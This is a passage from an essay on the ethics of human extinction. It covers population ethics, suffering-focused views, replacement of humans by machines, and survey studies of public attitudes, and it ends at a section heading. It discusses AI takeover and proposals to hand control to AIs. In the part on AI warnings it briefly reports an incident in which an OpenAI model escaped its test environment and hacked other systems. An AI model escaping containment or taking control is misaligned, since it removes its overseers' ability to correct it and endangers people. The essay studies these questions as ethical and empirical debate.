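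Barnett objected that this assumes preventing a takeover now would keep humans in control for billions of years. If it only postponed the loss of control by a few centuries, the benefit would be tiny by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thinks that humans will probably, but not certainly, lose control eventually. If there is a 1% chance that they would keep it permanently, and their future would be 10% better than the machines', preventing a takeover is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation.

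This makes the stakes astronomical again, but it does not show which future is better. If the machines' future were 10% better, then by the same calculation we should let them take over. For someone who thought the machines' future was equally likely to be better or worse by the same amount, the two possibilities would cancel out. Christiano's point about keeping our options open then becomes important, because humans who remain in control could learn more and change their minds, which they could not do if they were dead. This matters much less if, as Barnett expects, humans would lose control before they could use what they learned.

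Toby Tremlett raised the simpler objection that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before any AI could keep running without humans. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the machines would stop too, leaving no successors.

Barnett's charge that the usual case rests on a non-utilitarian preference is therefore fair to some people but not others. Even where it is fair, it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken. Duties to the dead and the final value of humanity are also non-utilitarian reasons, and neither requires believing that human genes are special. Barnett has said his argument matters only to people who accept the utilitarian framework.

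### Would the machines be conscious?

Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a technologically magnificent future with nobody to enjoy it. People who think AI systems will never be conscious can accept all of Barnett's reasoning about asteroids and still regard replacement as the loss of nearly everything.

Barnett thinks their view is deeply confused, because it assumes without justification that biological matter has a special quality that computers cannot reproduce. Functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, would largely agree. Barnett is also somewhat sympathetic to the view that satisfying preferences matters in itself. On that view, machines with complex preferences might have moral value even if we were unsure they were conscious, and the first of the three cases might not be as empty as it seems.

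Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, thought AI consciousness quite plausible but less probable than Barnett suggested. He also thought it a mistake to assume that conscious machines would have minds much like ours. They might have experiences only in brief episodes that ended with each task, or spurts of agony that stopped only when a human gave them positive feedback. A civilisation might contain countless minds or just one. Some of these possibilities would be far worse than having no conscious machines.

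As of late 2026, there is no agreement about whether any existing AI system is conscious, or about what evidence would settle the matter. On the total view, someone who is 80% confident that the machines would be conscious and flourish as much as humans, and who otherwise expects an empty future, should treat replacement as an expected loss of 20% of the future. On Bostrom's Earth-only figure, that is 2 × 10¹⁵ lives, or 250,000 times the number of people now alive. This uncertainty does not change an equivalence theorist's verdict on the killings.

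### Those who welcome succession

Some people would be glad to see machines take over from us. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton are among the best known. One of Christiano's online readers went much further than most, saying that even a paperclip maximiser would not be so bad, because human civilisation would have left a permanent mark on the universe. Another reader asked what that mark would be worth if nobody ever saw it.

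In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for a more careful kind of succession, in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions but humans do not die out. These AIs would think hard about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and better able to keep up with very fast technological change.

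Much of the case depends on how much value a human-run future would waste. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a sensible compromise among moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that the default future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The default would then have less than 1% of the value of the best future, which is even lower than MacAskill's illustrative figure of 10%. People who think a happy human world would already be close to the best will not be persuaded by this estimate.

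The proposal requires strong evidence before the handover that the AIs are not scheming. They should already have shown good judgement in less important matters, such as running a company. They should also have stable preferences but no wish to make their present values permanent. Humans might keep the resources near the Earth while the AIs used distant parts of space to create as much value as possible.

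Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters let other people decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives, while nobody may be able to remove a superintelligence that controls the courts. The proposal also includes political rights for digital minds, which could become numerous enough to outvote humans on nearly every decision. This looks like an ordinary extension of voting rights if those minds are conscious, but if they are not, humans would have given control of their future to voters with no interests of their own.

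On the total view, the human survivors might then make little difference to the value of the future, since almost all of it would depend on what the AIs did with the rest of space. For Frick, a few billion people living well on Earth might be enough to preserve what matters, even if machines controlled everything beyond it.

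## What if the future would hold more suffering than happiness?

The usual argument that extinction would destroy an enormous amount of value assumes that future people would have lives worth living. Suppose most of them would not, but their lives still counted for as much as ours, could still be added up, and still numbered 10¹⁶. The total would then be an enormous amount of misery, which extinction would prevent.

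### Two possible futures

Suppose that humanity's survival would lead to 10¹⁶ more lives, and that the future could go in one of two ways. In the good future, every life has a value of +1. In the bad future, everyone is as miserable as people in the good future are happy. Let *q* be the probability of the bad future and *w* the weight of suffering relative to an equal amount of happiness. Compared with having nobody afterwards, the expected value of survival is

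10¹⁶ × [(1 − *q*) − *qw*].

This is positive only if *q* is less than 1/(1 + *w*). If suffering and happiness count equally, survival is better as long as the bad future has less than a 50% chance. If suffering counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 9%. The table gives the expected value of survival, measured in good lives.

| Weight of suffering | 1% chance of the bad future | 10% chance | 60% chance |
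|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.8 × 10¹⁵ | +8 × 10¹⁵ | −2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | +8.9 × 10¹⁵ | −10¹⁵ | −5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | −10¹⁴ | −9.1 × 10¹⁶ | −6 × 10¹⁷ |

The number of future lives does not affect the threshold. With 10¹⁶ future lives, someone who gives suffering a weight of 10 and the bad future a 10% chance should expect survival to be worse than extinction by the equivalent of 10¹⁵ good lives, or 125,000 times the number of people now alive. With Bostrom's 10⁵² simulated lives, the expected loss would be larger.

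The formula also applies to a single future in which a fraction *q* of people live badly. If suffering has a weight of 100, a civilisation in which 99 people flourish for every one who is miserable is slightly worse than an empty world.

These figures only rank outcomes, and most people who think an empty world would be better still reject killing anyone to bring it about.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

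Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. On the mildest of these views, *w* is somewhat greater than 1. On the strictest, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, or happiness has no positive value at all. The philosopher Karl Popper, in a passage that Simon Knutsson (2022) cites, wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier.

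People with these views worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. A future with that much suffering counts as an s-risk even if it also contains a great deal of happiness. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) reports several factors that could make s-risks more likely or more severe, including conflict, malevolent leaders and large-scale space settlement. Space settlement could vastly increase the number of beings who might suffer.

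This could happen without anyone being cruel. People might create conscious computer programs to work for them or entertain them, and never ask whether the programs were suffering. A permanent dictatorship could also be an s-risk if it treated enough beings badly enough.

Knutsson's own argument is about which benefits justify putting others at risk, and it does not depend on adding up happiness and suffering. Driving fast to get a badly injured person to hospital slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but the chance of sparing that person chronic pain may justify the risk. It would be much harder to justify driving the same way to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the added pleasure a pure benefit, because it does not reduce anything bad. He thinks that creating happy people would be a pure benefit too, and that the risks of doing so would fall on beings who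 cannot consent.

Roberts defended populating a distant planet as a good bet for each person who might live there. Knutsson's argument makes it harder to extend that defence to humanity's whole future. The good and bad futures would probably contain different people, so the people who suffered in the bad one would never have had a chance at happiness in the good one.

But Knutsson's principle also seems to count against having children, since every child faces some risk of a terrible life and none can consent to it. Unlike the pedestrians a fast driver endangers, a child would not exist if the risk were not taken. Most parents think a very good chance of a happy life justifies a small risk of a miserable one. The principle is therefore more persuasive about risks to beings who will exist anyway than about creating new ones.

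### Benatar on existing and dying out

In his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument rests on four claims:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad unless someone is deprived of it.

If these claims are true, a person who never exists avoids pain, which is good, and misses out on pleasure, which is not bad. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar supports the last two claims by pointing out that we feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

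Benatar's argument goes further than the Asymmetry about creating people, which allows parents to have a happy child. On his view, even a wonderful life with a single pinprick would be worse than never existing. Many people take this as a reason to reject one of his claims. They might say that the absence of pain is good only in that it is better than pain, and that the absence of pleasure then seems bad in the same sense, since it is worse than pleasure. Benatar also argues separately that people's lives are much worse than they realise, and that they fail to notice because they remember and expect too much of the good.

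Knutsson notes that Benatar prefers extinction for other species as well as humans. But Benatar distinguishes between a species dying out because no new members are born and a species being killed. He thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Killing people deprives them of lives they have an interest in continuing, while people who are never born lose nothing. He can therefore oppose a nuclear war for much the same reasons as an equivalence theorist, even though he thinks the resulting empty world would be an improvement.

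### Counting the animals

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether efforts to prevent human extinction do more good than harm in expectation. They first imagine that humanity spreads through space much as it is now. Most people say they are content with their lives, which suggests that human welfare is positive, though optimism may bias their answers.

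Animals' lives are harder to assess. For every person, there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and they think the average life there is probably worse than no life at all. They expect factory farming to decline as moral concern grows and meat substitutes improve, but global meat consumption per person has risen for over 50 years. Most small wild animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die.

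The result depends heavily on how much each animal counts. Suppose an insect has a millionth as many neurons as a person. A million such insects count for as much as one person if we weight welfare by the number of neurons, or as much as 1,000 people if we weight it by the square root of that number. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, a future in space is good under the first weighting and bad under the second. They had little confidence in several of their other assumptions, and changing any of these could also reverse the answer.

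Even if most wild animals have bad lives, concern for animals does not consistently favour human extinction. Humans have mainly affected wild animals by destroying their habitats, which has reduced their numbers, and could one day treat their diseases. If only humans died out, wild populations might recover, and nobody would be left to help them. On the other hand, a 1% chance that space settlers would stock 1,000 planets with as much wildlife as Earth has adds ten Earths' worth of wild animals to the expected future.

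### What would future people want?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then ask what powerful future beings would value. Their values might match those we would hold after careful reflection, be exactly opposed to them, or concern things we do not care about. Exact opposition is unlikely because there are so many other things to want. Even the imaginary paperclip maximiser has no particular wish to prevent happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future beings to put much more effort into creating what we value than what we would hate.

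However, much suffering has come from indifference. Factory farmers want cheap meat, and the chickens' misery is a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but think that deliberately created happiness could outweigh it. A mind designed to be happy might produce far more happiness per unit of energy than a mind designed to work would produce suffering. They conclude that settling space would be good on most views that measure value by welfare, but not on strongly suffering-focused ones. In the two-outcome example, their argument is a reason to think *q* is low, but a large enough *w* can still reverse the verdict.

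### The reply

Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a response explaining why preventing extinction might do more harm than good. They had agreed to write a critique before doing much research. In the part about suffering, Aaron Bergman says he would not accept a week of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness. He thinks a perfectly rational person who cared only about their own experiences would refuse too.

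If he is right, no finite *w* is large enough for the worst suffering, but enough happiness could still make up for milder suffering. Suppose, for example, that making up for *s* units of suffering takes *s*/(1 − *s*/100) units of happiness. Then 50 units of suffering require 100 units of happiness, 90 require 900, and 99 require 9,900, while no amount of happiness is enough for 100.

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued that people already accept a tiny risk of something as bad as being tortured to death for modest benefits, since anyone who goes out could be kidnapped. Bergman answers that people are bad at reasoning about tiny probabilities, so their behaviour proves little. Bergman's point is fair, but people are also bad at imagining limitless happiness, which weakens the intuition that they should refuse the bargain.

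The critics themselves were not very pessimistic. Bergman gave a 30% chance that reducing extinction risk would be good in expectation if it changed nothing else. He gave a 75% chance that the work people actually do is good in expectation, mainly because making AI safe would also reduce s-risks. The other four gave probabilities between 50% and 95%.

### Replacements and side effects

Human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species might evolve and settle space, or extraterrestrials might settle the region we would have reached. They expect such beings to share fewer of our values and so create a future that is worse by our standards.

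Suppose a human future would have a value of −1. If humans die out, there is a probability *p* that others will settle space instead, and their future will be *x* times as bad. Extinction then has an expected value of −*px*, so preventing it is better only if *px* is greater than 1. If *p* is 20%, their future has to be more than five times as bad as ours. We have observed only one technological species, so it is hard to see how anyone could know whether it would be.

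The argument is much stronger if a misaligned AI causes human extinction. The AI would probably settle space, so *p* is close to 1, and its future would need to be only slightly worse than ours for the argument to hold. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think preventing an AI takeover is probably good even on a pessimistic view of humanity. Their conclusion assumes an AI civilisation would contain more suffering than a human one.

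Work against other extinction risks can also prevent lesser catastrophes. Most pandemics and wars would leave survivors, and a damaged society might develop dangerous technology in a hurry or adopt crueller values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes has half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They also expect work against extinction risks to encourage international cooperation, which could help prevent s-risks.

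### Option value

Even someone who expects the future to be bad might want humanity to survive for now. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, future generations could learn more about what is good and act accordingly. If they concluded that settling space would spread suffering, they could stay on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the term "option value" for the benefit of leaving them this choice. It appeals especially to people who are unsure of their moral views. Earlier generations were often confident of views that we now find repugnant, which is a reason to doubt our own.

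Our descendants would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settling space would be like. They would also have to care enough about doing right to resist strong economic incentives to expand. And they would have to coordinate, since a single group that left anyway could settle the galaxy.

People who met all these conditions would probably have created a fairly good future anyway. In the worst futures, indifferent or malicious beings would probably hold power, and our reasons for stopping would not move them. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* asks why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect carefully and change course.

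Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. They assume that we are equally likely to conclude, after ideal reflection, that preventing suffering matters most or that creating happiness matters too, and that good and indifferent beings are equally likely to control the future. The numbers are the value of settling space in each of the four cases.

| Our view after reflection | Indifferent beings in control | Good beings in control |
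|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good beings who agreed that suffering matters most would choose not to settle space, which would change the value of their case from −10 to 0 and raise the average to −1.25. If whoever was in control always chose not to settle when that was best, the average would be +25. The option not to settle therefore raises the average by 2.5 instead of 28.75, because nobody uses it in the case that contributes nearly all of the harm.

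*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes a similar objection from Lukas Gloor. He argues that people who prevent extinction now and leave suffering to wiser successors will have prepared only for the futures in which suffering is least likely to get out of hand. He still gives option value some weight, since our descendants may discover facts that change which risks matter most. The piece also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected, they could be too far apart to act together.

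Even wise and decent people might hesitate to use the option. In *A good exit*, Handfield distinguishes the goods a generation produces for itself from those it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose another generation would add 20 units of value to our lives, but its own members would have lives worth −50, with no prospect of improvement for later generations. Impartially, it would be better if they were never born, but we would lose 20 units by being the last generation.

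Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face this conflict if it lasts long enough, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. He thinks this is true even on optimistic theories of population ethics, since they too imply that some lives are so wretched that it would be better if nobody lived them. The same conflict could arise much earlier if a society had to decide whether to continue, and the people with the power to stop would lose the most by stopping.

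### Uncertainty between theories

Greaves and Ord argued that large numbers favour the total view under moral uncertainty, but they were comparing it with theories on which the stakes stay limited. If a theory gives suffering extra weight and then adds everything up, its stakes grow just as fast as the total view's.

For example, suppose someone gives a 90% probability to a theory on which *w* is 1 and a 10% probability to one on which it is 100. If the bad future has a 10% chance, survival is worth 0.8 per life on the equal-weight theory and −9.1 on the suffering-focused one. The probability-weighted average is −0.19, so extinction is the better outcome on average, even though the person thinks the suffering-focused theory is probably false.

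That calculation assumes that a happy life is worth the same on both theories. We could instead assume that a miserable life is equally bad on both, and that happiness has only a hundredth of its usual value on the suffering-focused theory. Survival is then worth −0.091 per life on that theory, and the average becomes +0.71. Neither theory determines which scale to use. Moral uncertainty is a reason to take suffering-focused views seriously, but it does not settle whether survival is better.

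### What each view would fund first

Knutsson asks what someone may do if they think human extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence. He sets aside killing and forced sterilisation and considers ordinary activities, such as publishing books, advising officials and arguing about public budgets. He thinks this person may argue for spending less on space settlement and more on preventing the extreme violence that happens now. They might also be more willing to help a country under attack than someone whose main fear was that the war could escalate and end humanity.

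Knutsson argues that if such acts are permissible for other people, they are permissible for this person too. They need not involve secrecy or dishonesty, and the motive may be concern for those who are worst off. This argument is convincing for public debate but less so for decisions that would expose everyone to a greater risk of early death, since Knutsson himself holds that people need a strong reason to impose a serious risk on others who have not agreed to it.

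The priorities in the table follow from each view, though people who share a view may disagree about what works best.

| View | What it would fund first | What it shares with people who want humanity to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly suffering-focused and hopeful | Preventing extinction in ways that also make the future kinder | Nearly all work on existential risk |
| Strongly suffering-focused | Preventing s-risks, including safeguards against the worst AI outcomes | Preventing great wars, making AI safe and keeping cruel people out of power |
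| Benatar's | Relieving the suffering of those who exist, and helping people avoid unwanted births | Preventing violent deaths |
| Focused on animals | Ending factory farming and learning how to help wild animals | Widening moral concern, if future people keep it |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most people who care about the long-term future should put substantial resources into preventing extinction, because the dangers are close and there are fairly clear ways to reduce them. They advise people with strongly suffering-focused views to look first at work that improves the future but isn't mainly aimed at survival.

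Knutsson suggests that people who want to prevent extinction should generally choose measures that also reduce the risk of severe suffering, or at least do not increase it. One of his examples is helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which could relieve suffering now and discourage later wars. The two sides disagree most about settling other planets, which some people value as protection against extinction and Knutsson regards as a way for suffering to spread.

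## What do ordinary people think is bad about extinction?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two wars. Philosophers discussed his guess for 35 years before anyone tested it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his question to members of the public in Britain and the United States, Oxford students, and people committed to preventing extinction.

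In a simpler first survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Most also felt strongly that it needed to be prevented. But Parfit and an equivalence theorist would both give those answers, so the survey could not show what people thought was bad about extinction.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

The main experiment had 1,251 British participants. Those in the control group considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations, and they saw no reason to specify a nuclear war. They lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more believable.

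The lower figure also makes it easier to agree with Parfit. In the earlier notation, going from no catastrophe to 80% dead is a loss of 0.8*Nd*, and going from 80% to 100% is a loss of 0.2*Nd* + *L*. The final 20% is therefore the greater loss if *L* is more than 0.6*Nd*, compared with 0.98*Nd* in Parfit's version. Someone who thought that having nobody afterwards was as bad as 70% of all the deaths would agree with Parfit about this example, though not about his own.

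Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100%. In the control group, 213 of 257 people gave this ranking. As Parfit had guessed, most of them thought the first difference was greater. Only 50, or 23%, chose the second, and Schubert and colleagues describe these people as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

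The remaining 77% do not necessarily hold an equivalence view. Someone who thought the lost future was as bad as four billion deaths would still have chosen the first difference. The percentages exclude anyone who ranked extinction as the best outcome, because they never reached the second question.

### What changes people's answers

Schubert and colleagues gave the other British participants one of four variations:

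- Animals: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- Sterilisation: 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children, but nobody dies.
- Long-term prompt: the deaths are the same as in the control group, but the instructions ask people to remember the long-term consequences. They add that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future.
- Utopia: unless everyone dies, humanity eventually enjoys a very long future that is better than today "in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression.

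The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
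| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The study included zebras to test whether sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the loss of the species. People presumably feel less sympathy for each zebra than for each human, and nearly twice as many found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras rather than humans. But many people think that individual animals matter less than their species, and don't think the same about humans. The higher figure for zebras could reflect this difference in values rather than more attention to the loss of the species.

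Sterilisation removes the deaths, but not all the harm. It prevents people from having children they want, unlike the philosophers' case, in which everyone freely decides not to have children. Going from none to 80% sterilised does this to four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. More than half of the British participants still thought the difference between none and 80% was greater. In the replication with 855 Americans, a larger share than in the control group thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

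The long-term prompt tests whether people overlook the future unless someone mentions it, but it also gives them information. Suppose a person in the control group assumed that losing 80% of humanity would permanently destroy half the value of the future. The loss in going from no catastrophe to 80% dead would then be 0.8*Nd* + 0.5*L*, and the loss in going from 80% to 100% would be 0.2*Nd* + 0.5*L*. The first loss is greater however large *L* is. This person could care about the future as much as Parfit did and still disagree with him because they doubted that the survivors would recover. The prompt may have changed some people's minds about recovery rather than about what matters.

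The utopia version added happiness and peace, and the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad was well above that in the prompted group. This suggests that people care how good the future will be, which fits the total view. But participants also read that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Those who think humanity has final value, or who want it to finish its projects, might have responded to that sentence rather than to the happiness of future people.

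Schubert and colleagues looked for people committed to reducing existential risk by recruiting through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and kept only the 71 who named it as their most important cause. Their answers show that how people respond to the question is related to how they spend their time, but not whether these people took up the cause because they already agreed with Parfit or came to agree with him after reading the arguments.

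### The reasons people give

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In the three studies that asked whether extinction within the next century would be good or bad, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said good.

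Coleman and colleagues also asked 185 Americans to rate possible reasons why extinction would be good or bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for why it would be bad were the loss of all human progress, our failure to fulfil our duty to protect future generations, and the suffering of the people dying. So people who are shown a list of reasons do not think only of suffering. But the list, like the long-term prompt, may have reminded them of losses they would not have thought of themselves.

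Most participants imagined extinction as a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. This is some evidence against the idea that people care only about suffering. It is weaker evidence against an equivalence view, since a painless extinction can still cut billions of lives short.

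*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a separate project by the same group (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues), tested whether people want humanity to last, apart from any concern for well-being. It compared a population of one million lasting 300,000 years with one of one billion lasting 300 years. People preferred the longer future, even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same in both.

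Frick's argument for humanity's final value gives a reason for this preference, but the total view doesn't. People may also have simpler reasons for it. An end only 300 years away may seem alarmingly close, and they may picture a population of one million as less crowded and easier on the planet. Coleman and colleagues planned to test whether people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity will continue for a long time. If so, the result would be closer to Scheffler's view.

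Other research gives a mixed picture of how people value additional lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey of 198 British people in which 69% preferred a world of two million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75 years. The larger population would have 24 times as many total years of life. People's preference for fewer, longer lives began to reverse once those lives reached about 150 years.

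But *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants did not share Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people. They wanted both higher total and higher average well-being. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged them to reflect, their preference for the higher total became stronger.

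### How likely and how important?

In Coleman and colleagues' first study, the median American put the chance of human extinction in the next century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. For 71% of the Americans, this threshold was higher than their estimate of the risk.

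Ordinary people's estimates of the chance of extinction may not be very reliable. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* cites an older survey by Spencer Greenberg in which over 30% of Americans put the chance of extinction within 50 years below one in ten million.

People's priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. In Coleman and colleagues' first study, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another group ranked it alongside seven other issues, it came sixth on average, ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order all ranked higher.

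Researchers tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority, then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. The comparison lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not significantly change how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

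In the other experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most did well on the practice questions, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among the untrained participants.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that judgements about priority may be "relatively fixed", but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over current problems, the control group averaged +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment. This gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention, though it is hard to interpret because the samples and questions were not identical.

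A low priority is not good evidence that people disregard future generations. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is a great deal even if future people don't count. Hopelessness is not an obvious explanation either, because 92% of participants in the first study thought some actions would reduce the risk at least slightly. They may doubt that anyone can identify the right actions, or think that people who need help now should come first. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the second possibility rigorously.

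### AI and the wording of warnings

Many recent surveys ask about extinction caused by AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More were worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

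These polls measure how much people worry, which depends on both how likely they think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some thought AI would not cause extinction, and others thought different threats were more urgent. People can hold either view and still think extinction would be terrible.

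There is less survey evidence on whether people would accept machines as successors. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 63% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. People might want to ban sentient AI because it could harm us, because we could make it suffer, or because they do not want anyone to replace us. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking people to compare human extinction that leaves the Earth empty with human extinction that leaves conscious machines living well.

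For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The test measures how well a message would mobilise the public to support AI regulation, which is the researchers' aim. A parent may be more likely to sign a petition about chatbots and children but still think that extinction would be far worse.

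A concrete example may make extinction easier to take seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In a second round, the consultancy replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. First-round participants had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

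Longer arguments can also change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause extinction. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies faced little outside intervention, attendees gave a median answer of about 50% before the event and about 70% afterward. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority, so the result shows little about how far an argument could change the general public's priorities.

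Some people worry that warnings about extinction distract the public from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained highly concerned about existing harms even after reading dramatic warnings. People seem able to worry about both at once, although a government still has to divide its budget between them.

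How large a risk sounds can also depend on the comparison. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that AI researchers may use a 10% chance of doom to express great uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane. The 30% threshold in Coleman and colleagues' research need not conflict with this. People can refuse to board a plane without giving up much, but making extinction prevention society's highest priority would mean putting it ahead of hospitals and schools.

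### Neglect of the future or a considered view?

Schubert and colleagues think that people tend to focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The best evidence for this is that reading a few sentences about the future raised the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. People who scored higher on a test of whether they check tempting wrong answers were also more likely to agree with Parfit. In a blog post about the study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views on the question may be relatively unstable, partly because most have thought little about it.

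But half of the British participants who read the prompt about the future, and about 60% of the Americans, still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. They had just read about the future, so they can't simply have forgotten it. They may think that people who exist have a stronger claim on us than people who might, or that an ordinary future would not be good enough to outweigh billions of deaths. The 183 Americans in the first survey expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better thought extinction was worse, which would make sense if they had weighed the future and were not especially hopeful about it.

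The prompt may also have influenced people by suggesting which answer the researchers wanted. The control version is not neutral either, because it describes the outcomes only by how many people die. To find out what people think after proper reflection, researchers would have to give them the best arguments on both sides, allow time to discuss them, and ask what they expect to happen to the survivors.

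Even then, the ethical question would remain. If people neglect the future, they have left something out, but that doesn't show how much the future should count. Narveson could remind everyone of the 10¹⁶ people who might live and still deny that their absence would be a loss. Even if most people reject Parfit's ranking after careful thought, they may be wrong, and so may the people who devote their careers to existential risk.

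The results matter more to philosophers who rely on what most of us believe. Those who argue that extinction must be uniquely bad because it seems so to everyone have to explain why 77% of the British control group disagreed. But 77% of the utopia group did find it uniquely bad, which equivalence theorists who appeal to common sense have to explain.

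## Do the lives of people alive today justify prevention on their own?

Most members of the public in Schubert's control group thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more than the last 20%. Someone who agrees with them, or who gives no weight to future people, may still want to spend a lot on preventing extinction.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should regard existential risk as very important but not as overriding everything else, and would need detailed calculations to decide where to direct their efforts.

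### The cost per life

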